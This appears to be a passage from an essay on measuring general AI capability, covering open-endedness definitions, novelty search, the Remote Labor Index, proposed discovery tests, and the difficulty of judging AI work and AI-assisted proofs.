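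Extending this series to zero would not give a reliable date for AGI, because the intervals depend on too many other things. Few developers paid attention to the first version for years, and then there was a large prize. Computing power grew throughout. The third version's starting point is also uncertain, because the foundation released a preview in July 2025. Counting from then makes that version's life 14 months, longer than the second version's.

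These intervals also measure how long AI takes to pass a test, while Chollet's criterion concerns how long people take to think of the next one. A long search that failed to find another such test would be evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence would depend on how many tasks people tried and what kinds.

If designers tried 300 independent ideas for tasks that people find easy and none defeated AI, evaluators could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such ideas would. When a share p of ideas would defeat AI, the probability that n independent ideas all fail to do so is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 1% and n is 300. Evaluators could never show that the share was zero, because a later idea might still succeed. Designers also copy each other and return to what worked before, so 300 of their ideas provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

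The search could become a measurement if it had fixed rules. For example, twenty designers might get two weeks and the same budget. A task would count if at least eight out of ten ordinary adults solved it within twenty minutes and the AI system failed nine times out of ten. The organisers would have to name a single system beforehand because, as Hernández-Orallo points out, a claim that AI can do two things often relies on a different system for each. They would also have to say whether physical tasks counted, since designers could otherwise succeed every time with a task such as tying a shoelace. Repeating the exercise with each new system would show whether the number of tasks that counted was falling.

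ARC Prize has not set terms like these, though its search has worked as a research programme. Even a well-run count would include only tasks that designers can state and score and that most people find easy. Finding a scientific question that deserves ten years' work is hard for nearly everyone, so the count would exclude it.

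## Judging open-ended work and discovery after the fact

An evaluator can judge a result without having described a good one in advance. A literary prize jury reads the novels and picks a winner without having said what the winner should be about. Some researchers want to judge AI in a similar way, by examining what a system has produced.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products could be aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. In one example, a student reads a laboratory's papers in order and tries to predict what the later ones will contain.

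Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in the student's prediction of paper T after reading the first t papers, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later paper T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the student has read, papers that are even harder to predict lie ahead.
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Reading more of the earlier papers always makes a later one easier to predict.

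These invented errors fit both conditions:

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

Unpredictability is not enough to make a system open-ended. A television screen full of random dots fails the novelty condition. Nobody can predict the next pattern, but a viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that no pattern is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and unrelated kind of noise, each channel may surprise the viewer, but the television fails the learnability condition because watching the old channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

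Learnability is a strict requirement, since one misleading paper that worsened the student's predictions would disqualify the whole laboratory. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows occasional setbacks. They also let an observer apply the definition over a limited period, because no finite record could show that a system's output will stay novel forever. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, stayed open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty levelled off.

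### Whose surprise counts?

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A mouse would find a series of new aircraft designs unpredictable but learn nothing from them. An engineering student would be surprised by the designs and learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight might not be surprised.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes measurable once an evaluator names the observer. That is a good answer to the charge that the definition is merely subjective, but it makes low scores hard to interpret, because a system can fail by being either too dull or too advanced for its observer. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who then improved by studying them. An average player would eventually stop learning from such a program because its play had become too strange.

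AlphaGo also shows that open-endedness in this sense differs from open-ended adaptability. It meets the definition for human experts but plays only one game, and Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended but not general.

The evaluator still has to decide in advance how to measure the observer's error. Hughes and colleagues insist on this because an observer who could choose the measure afterwards could make almost any system look open-ended. The measure determines which features count. For example, the student ignores a paper's font and tracks its methods. A student who tracked only methods would miss a laboratory's most important contribution if it were a new way of choosing questions.

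The two conditions also don't require the products to be important. A program could generate increasingly complex railway timetables for an imaginary country, each building on the last, and an observer who studied them might find them novel and learnable for years.

### Robots that ignored the goal

A score cannot always guide a system towards a good result, which is part of why results need judging afterwards. The best-known evidence is a maze experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011).

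They used a program that imitates evolution to produce small neural networks, each of which steered a simulated robot through a maze. The program tested many networks, selected some to reproduce with random changes, and repeated the process. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting them:

1. Goal-seeking selection favoured robots that finished closest to the exit.
2. Novelty search favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished. A robot's novelty was the average distance between its final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present.
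3. Random selection ignored what the robots did.

Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit. A robot stuck in a dead end scored well for being close to the exit, although it had to move away from the exit to make progress.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-seeking | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
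| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while search that rewarded closeness to the exit needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing at random.

The last row shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. Without them, a robot could reach new places by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about mazes. The designers also defined novelty as finishing somewhere new, which helps when the task is to get somewhere. However, novelty search still worked when they recorded up to 200 points along each robot's route.

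The experiment is more limited as evidence about measurement than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a score can be a bad guide for a search, but Lehman and Stanley still judged success by a standard they had fixed beforehand, whether a robot reached the exit, and that standard worked well. Closeness to the exit was a poor measure of partial progress, since it made robots in dead ends seem much nearer to solving the maze than they were. Scores for partial progress on a hard research problem could mislead in the same way, because a useful first step may look like a detour.

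### The Remote Labor Index

Most paid work has no built-in test of success, so a client has to look at the result and decide whether to accept it. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to AI using 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and music. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, and the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

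Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product that a professional made. The evaluation works as follows:

1. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and produces its own version.
2. Human judges compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The majority decision of three judges settles the result.

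The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so they had the judges assess each piece of work as a whole.

The best results have risen quickly:

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
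| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The number of projects completed by the best system rose from 6 of the 240 to about 99 in just over a year.

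Some of the early rise came from giving agents more time, tools and money. In 2025, some agents had a default limit of one hour. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents in the mid-2026 tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whereas agents in the first tests had spent an average of $2.34. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with much the same tools as Fable 5, so better models probably account for a good part of the increase.

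### What the client's brief decides

One brief is for a 3D model of an engagement ring, redesigned with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The designer must still decide how to hold the stone and what proportions will look right. No rule produces a beautiful ring, and the judges do not look for one particular design.

But the client's brief already settles the larger decisions of what to make, which materials to use and what form to deliver it in. A jeweller might have pointed out that the tips of a marquise-cut stone chip easily, and asked whether the wearer works with their hands. The AI agents could not have this conversation, because their instructions were "Do not ask any questions."

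In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) criticize the index and two similar tests for giving the AI one self-contained request, when human workers often exchange several messages with a client to find out what the client wants. The index also leaves out teamwork, open-ended contracts, and jobs such as search-engine marketing, whose results take time to appear. These exclusions make the projects easier to judge but remove much of the work of deciding what the problem is.

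Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, and not merely fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they arose. Pocket calculators, by contrast, replaced people who did sums, but could not do the jobs those people took next. The inference is reasonable for learning new kinds of work, but it does not extend to noticing that a client has commissioned the wrong thing.

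Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and graphic design. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for people. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Planning a project is more open-ended than drawing a ring to order, but someone at Epoch still chose the tasks and wrote the marking scheme.

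### Rediscovering relativity

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system that could do so would be an AGI.

The proposal answers Deutsch's objection that nobody can write a criterion for an idea that nobody has had. The evaluators know the theory, so they can recognise it, but the system has read only work by people who did not know it. They could also repeat the test with other discoveries and dates to make luck a less likely explanation.

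This test would be difficult to run properly. A scanned copy of an old book may have a modern introduction, and the people who teach the model to answer questions know what was later discovered, so either could reveal the answer to the model. The evaluators would also need to limit the number of attempts, since a system that proposed 10,000 theories of gravity might include the right one without being able to identify it.

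A 1911 cutoff also reveals much of the problem. Einstein had been working on gravity since 1907, and in 1911 he published a paper predicting that it bends light. Training data that included everything published by the end of that year would contain his account of what needed explaining and some of the main ideas for explaining it. To test whether a system could notice the problem on its own, evaluators would need an earlier cutoff and a question that doesn't mention gravity, such as what was most seriously wrong with physics.

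A pass would be impressive evidence of originality, but a failure would mean little, because almost everyone alive in 1911 would have failed too. Because the test checks answers against a known theory, a system that found an equally good theory that no human has thought of would get no credit unless the judges were prepared to study it on its merits.

### Solving old problems and posing new ones

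heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports Hassabis's view that solving conjectures is not enough and that AI would have to produce groundbreaking new ones. The most famous mathematical result of 2026 solved an existing conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits the error in that estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

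MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Riemann had posed the problem, and Alpöge, who had been drawn to it since university, chose to work on it and guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude helped to solve it by making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

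This makes the proof weak evidence about whether Claude can pose a good problem, though it doesn't diminish the achievement of finding a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. The same is true of OpenAI's solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids. Both problems were on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven worth $1 million each, so people already knew they were important.

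The Riemann proof is also an awkward case for Hughes and colleagues' definition, because people have not yet learned much from it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not why. People can evidently check a result without learning much from it, so an evaluator has to decide whether to reward a result for passing the check or for what people learn from it.

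Machines have been able to generate conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed conjectures about networks, and mathematicians later proved or refuted many of them. AI systems can also choose problems within limits that people set. Hughes and colleagues describe how AdA's training software selected tasks from 25 billion possible variants according to how much the agent could learn from them, but people had defined both the variants and that criterion.

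Posing a fruitful problem is much harder to measure, because its value depends on what happens afterwards. The Riemann hypothesis became important partly because mathematicians kept finding results that would follow from it, which nobody could have counted when Riemann posed it in 1859. Evaluators could collect problems from AI systems and from mathematicians and give them all to other researchers with the names removed, since researchers may work on a problem because someone famous posed it. After five or ten years, the evaluators could see which problems had led to methods that people used elsewhere.

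### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize also treats learning as a step towards discovery. It says an intelligence that can "ultimately accelerate innovation" must first be able to acquire skills, form abstractions and reason. The first three versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark test those abilities, and it plans to follow the third, a set of interactive games, with ARC-AGI-4.

A test of invention would differ considerably from the earlier versions, which rely on software to check results against a correct grid or a winning condition. Software could still score some inventions by what they do. For example, evaluators might provide a simulated workshop and measure how much water a device lifts, without having imagined the device themselves. The system being tested would choose how to lift the water, but the evaluators would already have set the goal, and inventors often have to start by recognising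 what people want.

### Slow judges and results that happen once

Judges for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison between an AI's work and a professional's. With three judges for each of 240 projects, evaluating one AI system takes about 137 hours of human time. Mazeika and colleagues expect this to increase as AI systems improve, because flaws in better work take longer to find. Early systems made obvious mistakes, such as producing an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

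AI judges would be faster, but they have been too generous. The Center for AI Safety built one that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. For one commission, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the file in the right software to see the 3D model's flaws. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

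Human judges agreed on 94.4% of their decisions in the 2025 tests, but this is weak evidence that they judged accurately, because nearly all the work was bad. Two judges who each failed 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Two of the researchers provided better evidence by rechecking 50 randomly chosen projects and finding none that the judges had wrongly rejected. Agreement will be more informative now that the best system passes 41.3% of the time, because judges passing projects at random at that rate would agree only about 52% of the time.

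When judges instead compared the work of two AI systems and could call it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether there was a difference at all. Even experts with a settled standard can be inconsistent, as the software maintainers in METR's study were.

More judges and more time would reduce these problems, but some results can't be repeated, because an idea is new to a judge only once and a discovery is new to the world only once. Nobody can now use the Riemann hypothesis to compare Claude with next year's models, because those models may have been trained on the proof.
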